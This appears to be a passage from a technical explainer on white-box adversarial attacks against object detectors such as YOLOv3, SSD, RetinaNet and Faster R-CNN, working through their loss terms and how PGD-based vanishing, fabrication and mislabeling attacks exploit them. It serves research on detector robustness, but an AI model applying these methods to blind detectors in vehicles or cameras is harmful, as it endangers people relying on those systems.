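# Choosing Which Training Loss to Attack in YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN

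## How object detectors work and what a white-box attack changes

An object detector is a program that finds the objects in an image. It returns a list of rectangles, each with a class label such as "car" and a confidence score. Self-driving cars, surveillance cameras and industrial inspection lines rely on object detectors. YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN are four widely used designs.

All four detectors are neural networks. Engineers train them by adjusting their weights to lower a loss, which measures how far the network's output is from human annotations. The loss has parts for whether a region holds an object, the object's class and the position of its box. In an adversarial attack, the weights stay fixed and the attacker changes the image's pixels, usually by amounts too small for a person to notice, until the output is wrong. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the weights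 and can compute how every pixel affects every part of the loss. Which part the attacker chooses to attack largely determines whether objects disappear, appear or change labels.

### From pixels to boxes

Suppose a detector receives a street photograph of a parked car and a pedestrian, scaled to 416 by 416 pixels. The first part of the detector, the backbone, turns the pixels into feature maps, which are coarse grids in which each cell holds a list of numbers describing the image around it. YOLOv3, the 2018 version of YOLO, uses grids of 13×13, 26×26 and 52×52 cells and predicts three boxes in each cell, for a total of 10,647 candidate boxes. *Daedalus* (2019), a paper about an attack on this detector, gives the same total. Larger images produce more boxes. *Uncertainty Estimation in One-Stage Object Detection* (2019) gives 120,960 for a 1024 by 1920 pixel image.

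Each candidate starts from an anchor, a preset box of a certain size and shape, and the network predicts how to shift and stretch it. YOLOv3 also gives every candidate an objectness score and one score per class. In detectors without a separate objectness score, the class scores serve the same purpose, as Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues point out in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (2024).

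Most of the 10,647 boxes cover road, sky or wall, and a confidence threshold removes them. The choice of threshold varies. *Fluently Lying* (Kang and Baek, 2026) used 0.25, the usual default for YOLO detectors, and *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives 0.70 as the default for Faster R-CNN.

Several boxes on the car will pass the threshold, because neighbouring cells and anchors respond to the same object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. It keeps the most confident box of a class, deletes every other box of that class that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. It measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose two boxes on the car each measure 100 by 60 pixels, and one lies 10 pixels to the right of the other.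 They share 5,400 square pixels and together cover 6,600, so their IoU is 0.82. This exceeds the limit of 0.65 that Kang and Baek used, so NMS would delete the less confident box. It would keep the pedestrian's box even if that overlapped the car's, because the two belong to different classes. All four designs here use NMS, though newer DETR-type detectors do not.

YOLO, SSD and RetinaNet are one-stage detectors. They predict the positions and class scores of all candidates in a single pass through the network, followed only by the threshold and NMS.

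Faster R-CNN has two stages. In *Faster R-CNN*, Ren, He and colleagues (2015) placed nine anchors at each of roughly 2,400 positions in the feature map. A small network, the region proposal network (RPN), gives each anchor an objectness score, regardless of class, and makes a first correction to its shape. The best-scoring regions, about 300 per image in their tests, go to a second network, which assigns each a class or rejects it as background and corrects the box again. Both networks use the same backbone features, so a change to the pixels affects both.

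### Matching candidates to annotations

For training, people have drawn a box around every object and labeled its class. Before computing a loss, the program selects which of the thousands of candidate boxes, called anchors, should predict each object. This step, called matching, compares anchors with the annotated boxes by IoU, and the detectors differ in how many anchors they accept.

*YOLOv3* (2018) has the strictest rule, matching each annotated object only to the anchor that overlaps it most. That anchor's targets are an objectness of 1, the right class and the right coordinates. Other anchors that overlap the object by more than a threshold carry no loss, and the remaining thousands have a single target, an objectness of 0. SSD can match several anchors to one object. According to *Automatic individual pig detection and tracking in surveillance videos* (2018), which uses SSD with 8,732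 anchors, it matches the anchor that overlaps the object most and every other anchor with an IoU above 0.5. Unmatched anchors would still dominate the loss, so SSD training keeps only the worst-scored of them, at most three for each matched anchor (*SSD*, 2015). In the RPN, an anchor counts as an object if its IoU with an annotated box exceeds 0.7 or is the highest for that object. It counts as background if its IoU is below 0.3 for all objects, and anchors that meet neither condition are ignored.

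An attacker who computes a training loss also runs this matching step, and can give it false annotations. An empty list leaves every candidate unmatched, so the target everywhere becomes "no object". Relabeling the car as a bus changes only the class target, because the boxes haven't moved and the matching stays the same. Adding an invented pedestrian to the empty road gives a few anchors there a person as their target.

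### One step of the attack

The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how far the attacker may go. With ε = 8, no colour value may end up more than 8 away from its original on the scale from 0 to 255. Within that limit the usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇L(xₜ, y) ) )

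Here xₜ is the image after t steps and y is the list of annotations. The gradient ∇L measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, α is the step size, and the projection Π brings every value back inside the budget. An older attack takes only one such step, of size ε.

Kang and Baek used ε = 8 and ten steps of 2. With those settings, and invented pixel values, the sixth step might look like this:

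| Original value | Before the step | Gradient | After moving by 2 | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 128 | +0.03 | 130 | 128 |
| 64 | 62 | −0.0004 | 60 | 60 |
| 200 | 202 | −1.7 | 200 | 200 |
| 254 | 255 | +0.2 | 257 | 255 |

The first value was already at its limit, so the projection cancels the move. The last value cannot go above 255, the brightest value an image can hold. The second and third values move equally far, although one gradient is about 4,000 times as large as the other.

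Because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, multiplying a loss by ten changes nothing when it is the only loss under attack. The scale does matter when the attacker adds several losses together. Suppose raising a pixel's value would increase the objectness loss at a rate of 0.5 and decrease the class loss at a rate of 0.1. The sum is positive, so the attack raises the pixel, even though this lowers the class loss that the attacker also wants to increase.

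Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and nearly always ended at a similar loss. They took this as evidence that attacks using only gradients will not do much better than PGD. Their networks classified digits and small photographs, though, and a detector's loss has more terms that can conflict with one another.

The perturbation budget ε does not always mean the same thing in different papers. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) reports that ε strictly bounds the total change to the image in one attack, but only the change at each step in another. A third attack, set to ε = 5, changed pixels by up to 7.

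### Towards a false answer or away from the true one

The formula above adds the step, which raises the loss. With the true annotations, this pushes the output away from the correct answer but not towards any particular wrong one. To cause a specific error, an attacker writes a false list of annotations and puts a minus sign in front of α, which lowers the loss and pulls the output towards that list. An attack can combine the two, as in Winter and colleagues' targeted objective, which raises the loss for the true label while lowering it for the chosen one.

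The first method, raising the whole loss, gives little control over which error the detector makes. Chow and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN this way on four sample images. In three of them the detector reported objects that were not there, and in the fourth, a picture of two cats, it reported nothing. Switching between lowering and raising the same loss can also reverse the outcome. In their attacks, lowering the objectness loss with an empty list as the target removes objects, while raising it fills the image with false ones.

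Researchers sort attacks by the error each is meant to cause. A vanishing attack makes the detector miss objects, so the car in the street photograph gets no box. A fabrication attack makes it draw boxes where there are no objects. A mislabeling attack leaves the boxes in place but changes their classes, for instance from stop sign to umbrella. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any mix of these errors.

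### What the scores measure

The standard accuracy score for detectors is mean average precision (mAP). A reported box counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU with an annotated box passes a threshold, usually 0.5. For one class, the evaluator ranks the boxes by confidence and works down the list, tracking precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of annotated objects found so far). Average precision is the mean precision over evenly spaced levels of recall, and mAP is the mean over all classes. Nguyen and colleagues also average over several IoU thresholds, which is one reason to compare mAP values only within a paper.

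In the earlier example with a car and a pedestrian, mAP is 1 if the detector finds both and reports nothing else. It is 0 if the detector reports no boxes, or if it places both boxes perfectly but labels them "bus" and "dog". If the detector reports both correct boxes with a confidence of 0.6 but ranks nine false boxes of the same class above each one, precision is only one in ten when the correct box is reached, so mAP is 0.1.

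The same thing happens in experiments. On Pascal VOC, a standard collection of annotated photographs, Chow and colleagues lowered YOLOv3's mAP from 83.43 percent to 0.32 percent with a vanishing attack, 0.25 percent with a fabrication attack and about 3 percent with mislabeling attacks. The number of reported boxes fell sharply under the vanishing attack, rose sharply under the fabrication attack and hardly changed under the mislabeling attacks. The near-zero values may be partly due to the set-up, since Winter and colleagues reran these attacks and got 17 percent, 37 percent and 16 to 21 percent, respectively.

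Kang and Baek ran the same PGD attack, which lowers the summed confidence of all boxes, on two detectors. YOLOv3-tiny, a small YOLO, lost 96 percent of its mAP, and EMS-YOLO lost 92 percent. YOLOv3-tiny also lost nearly all its boxes, but EMS-YOLO kept 71 percent of its boxes, almost all of them wrong. EMS-YOLO is a spiking network, whose units exchange brief pulses. Three other spiking detectors lost their boxes as YOLOv3-tiny did, so this is a single case, but it shows that an attack designed to suppress boxes can collapse mAP while leaving most of the boxes in place.

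One remedy is to score position separately. Winter and colleagues merge all classes into one before computing average precision, so wrong labels don't lower the score. They tested a mislabeling attack and an untargeted attack, both tuned on Faster R-CNN, and each cut YOLOv3's mAP by about 70 percent. The untargeted attack also lowered the merged score by 70 percent, but the mislabeling attack lowered it by only 18. mAP can also exaggerate the damage. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes cars that the detector still found, but in several fragments or in one box with an IoU just under 0.5. Each counts as a miss, though a driving system would still detect that something was there.

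Attack success rate measures how often an attack causes the intended error, so its definition depends on the goal. For vanishing, Chow and colleagues measure the share of originally detected objects that no box covers after the attack. For mislabeling, they measure the share whose box stays in place and now has the chosen label. For fabrication, they measure the share of images with more boxes than before, so one extra box counts as much as a hundred. The required overlap also varies, with an IoU of 0.3 in one attack and 0.5 in another. According to *BadDet+* (2026), a study of attacks planted during training, the usual rate for mislabeling includes cases where the true label survives on a second box, so a high rate does not guarantee that the attack removed the true label. The same paper rejects mAP as a measure of disappearance.

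### Why every overlapping box must fail

An attacker can defeat a classifier by changing its one answer for the image, but a detector produces many candidate boxes for the same car. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) puts the number that overlap an object in the hundreds or thousands. NMS normally keeps only the highest-scoring box, but if the attack pushes that box's score below the threshold, NMS keeps the next one and the car is still detected. To erase the car, the attacker has to push every overlapping candidate below the threshold at once.

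This makes erasing an object harder than fooling a classifier, but in the experiments of *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* (2024), vanishing attacks still succeeded more often than mislabeling attacks on every detector tested, both one-stage and two-stage. Mislabeling is probably harder because it has to meet more conditions: a box must survive in the right place, and one particular wrong class must score highest for that box.

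White-box access also removes much of the difficulty, because a training loss is a sum over candidates and its gradient combines the gradients from each of them. With an empty list of annotations, YOLOv3's objectness loss covers all 10,647 boxes, so each attack step targets all of them at once. Its class loss, computed from the true annotations, covers one matched box per object. Other boxes on the same object change only because they share features with the matched box.

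## The loss terms of YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN

Almost all the candidate boxes in a training image cover background. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017), which introduced RetinaNet, reports that one-stage detectors evaluate 10,000 to 100,000 candidates per image, of which only a few contain objects. If every candidate counted equally, background would make up most of the loss. Each of the four designs corrects for this differently, and the correction largely determines which boxes a loss term covers.

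### Scores, penalties and box offsets

A detector's raw output for a score is a logit, a number of any size. YOLOv3 and RetinaNet turn each logit z into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 3 gives 0.95 and a logit of −3 gives 0.05. The usual penalty is binary cross-entropy,

BCE(p, t) = −t · log p − (1 − t) · log(1 − p)

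where p is the predicted probability and t is the target, 0 or 1. With a target of 1, a prediction of 0.95 costs 0.05 and a prediction of 0.05 costs 3.0.

SSD and the second stage of Faster R-CNN use a softmax instead. It turns a list of logits into probabilities that add up to 1 by dividing each eᶻ by the sum of all the eᶻ values, so one class can gain probability only if others lose it. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class.

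To locate an object, the network predicts how the object's box differs from the anchor. In SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, the horizontal target is the distance between the two centres divided by the anchor's width, and the width target is the logarithm of the ratio of the object's width to the anchor's. The vertical targets work the same way. Suppose a car is 100 pixels wide and the anchor is 80 pixels wide, with its centre 10 pixels to the left of the car's. The horizontal target is 10/80 = 0.125 and the width target is log(100/80) = 0.22.

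The penalty for an error d in one of these numbers is the smooth L1 loss, which *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015) defines as 0.5d² if d is between −1 and 1, and |d| − 0.5 otherwise. Large errors therefore add less to the loss than they would under a squared penalty, so a few badly placed boxes don't dominate training.

### YOLOv3

In *You Only Look Once*, Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) built the loss of the first YOLO entirely from squared errors. Cells without objects pushed the confidence scores towards zero and often overpowered the gradient from cells with objects. To counter this, the loss multiplied the confidence error of boxes without an object by 0.5 and the position errors by 5. It counted class errors only in cells that contained an object.

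YOLOv3 keeps this division into three parts but changes the penalties. The *YOLOv3* paper describes them in words, without a formula. Written out, they are:

L_obj = Σ BCE(o, 1) over matched boxes + Σ BCE(o, 0) over unmatched boxes

L_class = Σ BCE(p_c, y_c) over matched boxes and all classes c

L_box = Σ (t̂ − t)² over matched boxes and their four coordinates

Here o is a box's objectness, p_c is its probability for class c, and y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. In the last line, t̂ is the target for a coordinate and t is the prediction.

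The sum over unmatched boxes leaves out those that overlap an object too much to count as background. The YOLOv3 paper sets the limit at an IoU of 0.5, but *Car Detection using Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018) gives 0.7 for the implementation. The higher limit excludes fewer boxes from the objectness loss. In the first YOLO, the objectness target for a matched box was its IoU with the annotated object. In YOLOv3 the target is 1, which *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024) describes as a move from a soft to a hard label.

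In the street photograph with one car and one pedestrian, two of the 10,647 candidate boxes match an object. For a detector trained on the 80 classes of COCO, another standard collection of annotated photographs, the box loss then has 8 terms, the class loss has 160, and the objectness loss has one for nearly every candidate.

YOLOv3 has no background class, and its class loss excludes background boxes. A box on empty road can therefore give "car" a probability of 0.9 without penalty, as long as its objectness is near zero. The classes also don't compete with one another, because YOLOv3 uses a separate sigmoid for each class to allow for overlapping labels such as "woman" and "person".

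YOLOv4 covers the same boxes with each term. Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, give its objectness loss as a sum over boxes with and without objects, with a weight between 0 and 1 on those without, and its class loss as a sum over boxes with objects only. The main change is in the box term, which becomes

L_box = 1 − IoU + ρ²/c² + αv

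where ρ is the distance between the centres of the predicted and annotated boxes, c is the diagonal of the smallest box that encloses both, v measures the mismatch in their proportions and α is a weight. This term scores the box as a whole, whereas YOLOv3 penalizes each of the four coordinates separately.

### When YOLOv3 reports a box

In YOLO, a box's score for a class is its objectness multiplied by its probability for that class. Redmon and colleagues introduced this product in the first version. For example, a box on a car with an objectness of 0.95 and a probability of 0.98 for "car" scores 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931. The detector reports the box if its score exceeds the confidence threshold, which *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* set to 0.3.

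If only the objectness changes, it must fall to 0.3 / 0.98 = 0.306, which takes its logit from 2.94 to −0.82, a drop of about 3.8. If only the class probability changes, it must fall to 0.3 / 0.95 = 0.316, which takes its logit from 3.89 to −0.77, a drop of about 4.7.

The class logit has to fall further only because its probability starts closer to 1. Swapping the two starting values would swap the drops. Lowering both logits together helps little, since each still has to fall by about 3.2.

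Lowering the objectness lowers the scores of all 80 classes, whereas lowering the probability for "car" leaves the other 79 unchanged. A class probability can't exceed 1, so no class score of the box can exceed its objectness. If the objectness falls to 0.29, the detector drops the box whatever its class. If only the "car" probability falls and "truck" has a probability of 0.5 on the same box, the score for "truck" is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, and the detector now reports a truck.

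The box-regression loss is not used in this calculation, but moving a box can still affect the output by changing which boxes overlap enough for NMS to delete them.

### SSD

SSD has no objectness score. It adds background to the list of classes and trains one softmax over all of them, so each box has 81 class scores on COCO. The *SSD* paper gives the loss as

L = (L_class + α · L_box) / N

L_class = −Σ log p_u over matched boxes − Σ log p₀ over selected background boxes

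where N is the number of matched boxes, p_u is the probability of the correct class and p₀ is the probability of background. L_box is the smooth L1 loss over matched boxes only, and the weight α is 1.

SSD selects background boxes by hard negative mining, which keeps only those with the highest loss, up to three per matched box. Suppose 10 of its 8,732 boxes match an object and each has a loss of 0.5, for a total of 5. The other 8,722 are easy, and each gives background a probability of 0.99. Each has a loss of only about 0.01, but together they total about 88, far more than the matched boxes' 5. SSD keeps only 30 of them, so 40 boxes contribute to the class loss and the other 8,692 do not. According to the SSD paper, this made training faster and more stable.

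The selection depends on the current scores, so it can change between attack steps. A background box that starts to resemble an object will enter the selection, and one that the attack has already pushed towards background can drop out.

An SSD box's score for a class is simply the softmax probability of that class. Suppose a box gives "car" 0.931, background 0.060, "bus" 0.005 and all the other classes together 0.004. There are several ways to bring "car" below 0.3:

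| Change to the logits | Size of the change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower "car" | 3.4 | Background leads and SSD reports nothing |
| Raise background | 3.6 | Background leads and SSD reports nothing |
| Lower "car" and raise background | 1.8 each | Background leads and SSD reports nothing |
| Raise "bus" | 6.0 | SSD reports a bus with a score of 0.68 |

Lowering one logit and raising the other splits the required change almost equally between them, because a softmax depends only on the differences between logits. YOLOv3's product does not reduce the change needed in each logit this way. The last row shows how the same loss can also change a label. Probability removed from "car" moves to other classes, and if it moves to another object class, the box remains.

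How far a logit moves for a given change in the pixels depends on the network and the image, so these distances don't measure how hard a detector is to attack. For example, SSD's distance of 3.4 doesn't make it an easier target than YOLOv3, whose distance is 3.8.

The distances also depend on the threshold. For evaluation, the *SSD* paper used a threshold of 0.01 and kept the 200 highest-scoring boxes per image. At that threshold, "car" would have to fall by 7.2 on its own. A vanishing attack can therefore succeed at a threshold of 0.3 while the box remains in the list used to compute mAP.

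### RetinaNet

RetinaNet keeps nearly all its background boxes and reduces the weight of the easy ones. Lin and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the focal loss,

FL(pₜ) = −αₜ · (1 − pₜ)^γ · log pₜ

where pₜ is the probability that the detector gives to the correct answer. If the target is 1, pₜ equals the predicted probability p, and if the target is 0, pₜ equals 1 − p. With γ = 0 and no weight αₜ, the formula is ordinary cross-entropy. They used γ = 2, and set αₜ to 0.25 for a target of 1 and 0.75 for a target of 0.

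The factor (1 − pₜ)² shrinks the loss for predictions that are already right. At pₜ = 0.9 the factor is 0.01, so the loss is a hundredth of the cross-entropy. At pₜ = 0.5 it is 0.25, and for badly wrong predictions it is close to 1.

RetinaNet has about 100,000 anchors per image and one sigmoid for each of 80 classes, which makes 8 million probabilities. If each has pₜ = 0.99, cross-entropy adds up to about 80,000, while the focal loss adds up to about 6. One background anchor with a probability of 0.6 for "car" adds 0.25 to the focal loss, as much as roughly 330,000 of the easy probabilities.

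RetinaNet matches an anchor to an annotated box if their IoU is at least 0.5, and treats the anchor as background if its IoU with every box is below 0.4. Anchors in between don't contribute to the loss. RetinaNet sums the class loss over all other anchors and divides it by the number of matched anchors. The box term is again a smooth L1 loss on matched anchors.

On the same network, Lin and colleagues' best mining setting reached an average precision of 32.8, compared with 36.0 for the focal loss. In YOLOv3, however, the focal loss lowered mAP by about 2 points. The *YOLOv3* paper suggests, without much confidence, that the separate objectness score already solves the problem, because most boxes have no class loss.

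RetinaNet's original design has no background class. Each anchor has one class output per object class, and the target for a background anchor is zero for all of them. Some attack papers nevertheless describe RetinaNet's class loss as including a background class. *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* does so and treats RetinaNet like SSD.

The description is still right about the effect, since the class loss trains the model to predict "no object" and minimizing it with all-zero targets can remove a box. The term "background-inclusive class loss" therefore covers both designs. An attack on SSD can raise the background logit, which lowers every object class's score at once. RetinaNet has no background logit, so the attack has to lower the score of each class that is above the threshold.

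RetinaNet's score for a class is its sigmoid probability. A "car" score of 0.931 falls below 0.3 if its logit drops by 3.4, the same drop as in SSD when only the "car" logit changes. At the 0.05 threshold that Lin and colleagues used, the logit must drop by 5.5. Raising the "bus" logit would not lower the "car" score, because the sigmoids are independent, and the detector could report both labels for the same box.

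### Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN

Faster R-CNN has a loss for each of its two stages. Ren and colleagues define the loss of the RPN as

L_RPN = (1/256) · Σ BCE(pᵢ, pᵢ*) + (10/2,400) · Σ pᵢ* · L_box,ᵢ

where pᵢ is the objectness of anchor i and the target pᵢ* is 1 for an object and 0 for background. L_box,ᵢ is the smooth L1 loss over the anchor's four offsets. The factor pᵢ* removes the box term for background anchors. The two weights, 1/256 and 10/2,400, are nearly equal, so both terms have similar influence. The exact balance mattered little in training. When Ren and colleagues varied the 10 between 0.1 and 100, mAP stayed between 67.2 and 69.9 percent.

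The RPN computes its loss on a random sample of 256 anchors, at most half of them object anchors. A typical image has about 20,000 anchors, and about 6,000 remain after training discards those that cross the image's edge, so each sample covers only about 4 percent of the usable anchors. An attacker who runs the training code unchanged gets a new sample at every step.

The second stage, or detection head, comes from *Fast R-CNN*. For each region, Girshick gives the loss as

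L_head = −log p_u + [u ≥ 1] · L_box

where u is the region's correct class, class 0 is background and the bracket equals 1 for objects and 0 for background. The class probabilities come from a softmax over the object classes and background, as in SSD. This loss also covers a sample. Girshick took 64 regions per image, a quarter of them with an IoU of at least 0.5 with an object. The rest served as background and had an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5, which excludes regions far from any object.

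Faster R-CNN uses objectness only to rank regions for selection, whereas YOLOv3 multiplies it into the final score. The RPN first removes regions that overlap a higher-ranked one with an IoU above 0.7, then selects from the rest by rank. The final score is the softmax probability from the head, so lowering every objectness logit by the same amount would not change the ranking or the output. To keep a car from reaching the second stage, an attack has to make the regions on the car rank below regions elsewhere.

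An experiment by Ren and colleagues shows how much the ranking contributes. They took a detector trained on regions from an older method and gave it regions from an RPN. They then replaced the best-ranked regions with random ones:

| Regions passed on | mAP, best-ranked | mAP, random |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.1 | 44.6 |
| 300 | 56.8 | 51.4 |
| 1,000 | 56.3 | 55.8 |

With 1,000 regions, the objectness scores hardly mattered because enough good regions were selected by chance. With 300 regions, using the raw anchors instead of the RPN's corrected boxes lowered mAP from 56.8 to 52.1. The RPN's box loss can therefore affect whether the head recognizes an object, because it determines which part of the image the head receives.

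Once a region reaches the head, the arithmetic is the same as for SSD. For a "car" probability of 0.931 to fall below 0.3, its logit must drop by 3.4. It must drop by only 1.8 to fall below 0.70, the default threshold that Chow and colleagues give for Faster R-CNN.

Ren and colleagues' released code for joint training computes the gradient of the head's loss with the RPN's boxes held fixed. The gradient therefore includes the effect of the pixels on the features inside a region, but not their effect on where the region lies. An attack that takes its gradients from such code omits the same effect.

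*Cascade R-CNN* (Cai and Vasconcelos, 2017) extended this design to three detection heads in a row. Each head corrects the boxes and passes them to the next, and the IoU a region needs to count as an object rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and then 0.7. Each head has its own softmax loss, which includes a background class, and its own box loss. With the RPN's two losses, this makes eight: one objectness, three class and four box-regression. *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* also counts eight losses, although it describes the heads as repeated RPNs.

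Cascade R-CNN combines the class probabilities of all three heads into the final score. If it averages them and each head gives "car" 0.931, driving one head's probability to zero leaves a score of 0.62. Driving two to zero leaves 0.31, which is still above a threshold of 0.3. An attack therefore has to affect all three heads, though this may be easier than it sounds because they share backbone features.

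### What happens with an empty list of annotations

Several of these losses fail if an attacker replaces the annotations with an empty list. The *SSD* paper sets the loss to 0 when no box matches an object, which leaves no gradient. RetinaNet divides its loss by the number of matched anchors, which would be zero. No region would qualify as background in Faster R-CNN's detection head under Girshick's rule, because none could have an IoU of at least 0.1 with an annotated object. YOLOv3's objectness loss still works, as does the RPN's, which fills its sample with background anchors.

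An attacker has to change the published rules for selecting or weighting boxes to erase every object through the other losses. *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* avoided this by removing only the target object from the list and using images with at least two detected objects.

| Detector | Number of losses | Objectness loss covers | Class loss covers | Box-regression loss covers | Condition for reporting a box |
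|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 3 | All boxes except unmatched ones that overlap an object by more than 0.5 | Matched boxes; no background target | Matched boxes | Objectness × class probability exceeds the threshold |
| SSD | 2 | No such loss | Matched boxes and up to three times as many background boxes; background is a class | Matched boxes | Softmax probability exceeds the threshold |
| RetinaNet | 2 | No such loss | All anchors except those with an IoU of 0.4 to 0.5; background is zero for every class | Matched anchors | Sigmoid probability exceeds the threshold |
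| Faster R-CNN | 4 | 256 sampled anchors in the RPN | Sampled regions in the head; background is a class | Object anchors in the RPN and object regions in the head | Region ranks high enough in the RPN, and softmax probability exceeds the threshold |
| Cascade R-CNN | 8 | Sampled anchors in the RPN | Regions in each of three heads; background is a class | Object anchors in the RPN and object regions in each head | Region ranks high enough in the RPN, and the heads' combined probability exceeds the threshold |

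## Which loss serves which attack goal

To cause a particular error, an attacker chooses a list of annotations, the loss terms to compute from it, and whether to lower or raise those terms. The TOG (targeted adversarial objectness gradient) attacks for different goals differ only in these three choices. Chow and colleagues tested them on YOLOv3, SSD and Faster R-CNN.

### The four TOG attacks

All four attacks use PGD and differ only in the gradient and its sign:

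Vanishing: xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign( ∇L_obj(xₜ, ∅) ) )

Fabrication: xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇L_obj(xₜ, ∅) ) )

Mislabeling: xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign( ∇L(xₜ, y*) ) )

Untargeted: xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇L(xₜ, y) ) )

∅ is an empty list, y is the true list of annotations, and y* has the same boxes as y but new labels. L_obj is the objectness loss and L is the total training loss.

The vanishing attack on YOLOv3 uses an empty list, so every candidate box has an objectness target of 0 and the loss is −Σ log(1 − o), where o is a box's objectness. The derivative of each term with respect to the box's objectness logit is o. In the photograph of a car and a pedestrian, a box on the car with an objectness of 0.95 therefore has a weight of 0.95 in the gradient, compared with 0.001 for a box on empty road with an objectness of 0.001. The attack pushes hardest on the boxes it has to remove, and pushes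 less on each box as its objectness falls.

The fabrication attack reverses the sign, and the same weights suit this goal less well because the largest are on the boxes around the car and the pedestrian, which the detector already reports. Among the other boxes, one with an objectness of 0.1 has a hundred times the weight of one at 0.001, so false objects probably appear first where the detector was already unsure. A box's weight grows as its objectness rises, which speeds up the attack. Raising objectness alone can be enough to create a false object, because a box on empty road may already have a high class score, which YOLOv3's training never penalized.

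The untargeted attack raises the training loss, which has opposite effects on the objectness of matched and background boxes. For the two boxes that match an object, it lowers the objectness and the probability of the correct class, and moves the box away from its true position. For nearly all the other 10,645 boxes, the target objectness is 0, so raising the loss raises the objectness. The attack therefore pushes the detector to miss the car and to report many false objects on the road. Background boxes far outnumber matched ones, which may be why false objects appeared in three of the four sample images that Chow and colleagues attacked this way.

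This overlap between goals also shows in how the formulas changed. The earlier paper, *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020), raises the whole loss against the detector's own predictions and calls this fabrication. The later paper uses almost the same formula for the untargeted attack, but with true annotations instead of the detector's predictions.

The earlier vanishing attack also used the whole loss, with an empty list of objects. For YOLOv3, this is equivalent to lowering the objectness loss, because no box matches an object, so the class and box-regression losses have no terms, and the sign function cancels the constant weight on the objectness loss. The two papers report nearly the same mAP, 0.31 percent in the earlier one and 0.32 percent in the later one.

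### Class loss or whole loss for mislabeling

In the later paper, Chow and colleagues describe the mislabeling attack as focusing on the class loss and leaving the gradients of the other two parts unchanged. Their equation, however, lowers the whole loss. The difference is small when the attack begins. Suppose YOLOv3 gives the car's box an objectness of 0.95, a "car" probability of 0.98 and a "bus" probability of 0.01, and the attacker changes the label to "bus". For binary cross-entropy, the derivative with respect to a logit is the prediction minus the target:

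| Output | Prediction | Target | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Car" | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| "Bus" | 0.01 | 1 | −0.99 |
| Objectness | 0.95 | 1 | −0.05 |

The class terms dominate because only the class targets are wrong. The box-regression loss is small at this point because the box is still in the right place.

The two versions behave differently if the attack damages the box along the way. If the objectness falls to 0.4, the derivative of its loss term becomes −0.6, and lowering the whole loss now pushes the objectness back up. Lowering the box-regression loss likewise counteracts any shift in the box's position. An attack on YOLOv3's class loss alone has neither correction, so the car may disappear instead of becoming a bus. However, the objectness and box terms can push a pixel in the opposite direction from the class terms.

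Nguyen and colleagues describe mislabeling as lowering the full training loss for a new label, while *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* uses only the class losses. Chow and colleagues report no comparison of the two approaches.

### Rewriting the annotations

An attacker can also target a single object by changing only its entry in the list of boxes and labels. In *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks*, the vanishing attack deletes that object's box and label, and the mislabeling attack keeps the box but replaces the label with a random class. The untargeted attack leaves the list unchanged.

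Suppose the attacker deletes the car from the list but keeps the pedestrian. The pedestrian's box still has an objectness target of 1, so lowering the loss helps preserve it. The car's matched box now has a target of 0 instead of 1. The loss had left out other boxes on the car because they overlapped an annotated object. They no longer do, so they also get a target of 0. This suits the attack, since every box on the car has to fall below the threshold.

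Relabeling the car as a bus does not have this effect in YOLOv3. Only the matched box gets "bus" as its class target. The neighbouring boxes still have no class loss, so they may go on predicting "car". NMS compares only boxes of the same class, so the detector could report both a car and a bus in the same place.

An attacker usually has no human annotations for the image and instead uses the detector's output on the unmodified image as labels. This makes little difference to a vanishing attack, which only has to remove what the detector found. It matters for an untargeted attack if the detector missed an object, because that object's boxes then count as background. Raising the loss raises their objectness and can make the detector find the object.

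A longer list can also produce false objects. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called AFOG, which normally uses the detector's predictions with a confidence above 0.5 as its annotations. The fabrication version removes this threshold, so many weak and mistaken predictions enter the list, and sets the confidence of each to 1. It then lowers the loss computed against this list. TOG's fabrication attack only pushes the detector away from predicting an empty image, without specifying what should appear, whereas AFOG's gives every false object a position and a class.

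### Which losses to use in each detector

Detectors differ in which loss controls whether a box appears, so the same attack goal can require attacking different losses. *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* sets out which losses to attack for five detectors. Its attacks use a version of TOG (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *Adversarial Objectness Gradient Attacks in Real-time Object Detection Systems*).

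| Detector | Vanishing | Mislabeling | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Objectness | Class | Objectness, class and box-regression |
| SSD | Class | Class | Class and box-regression |
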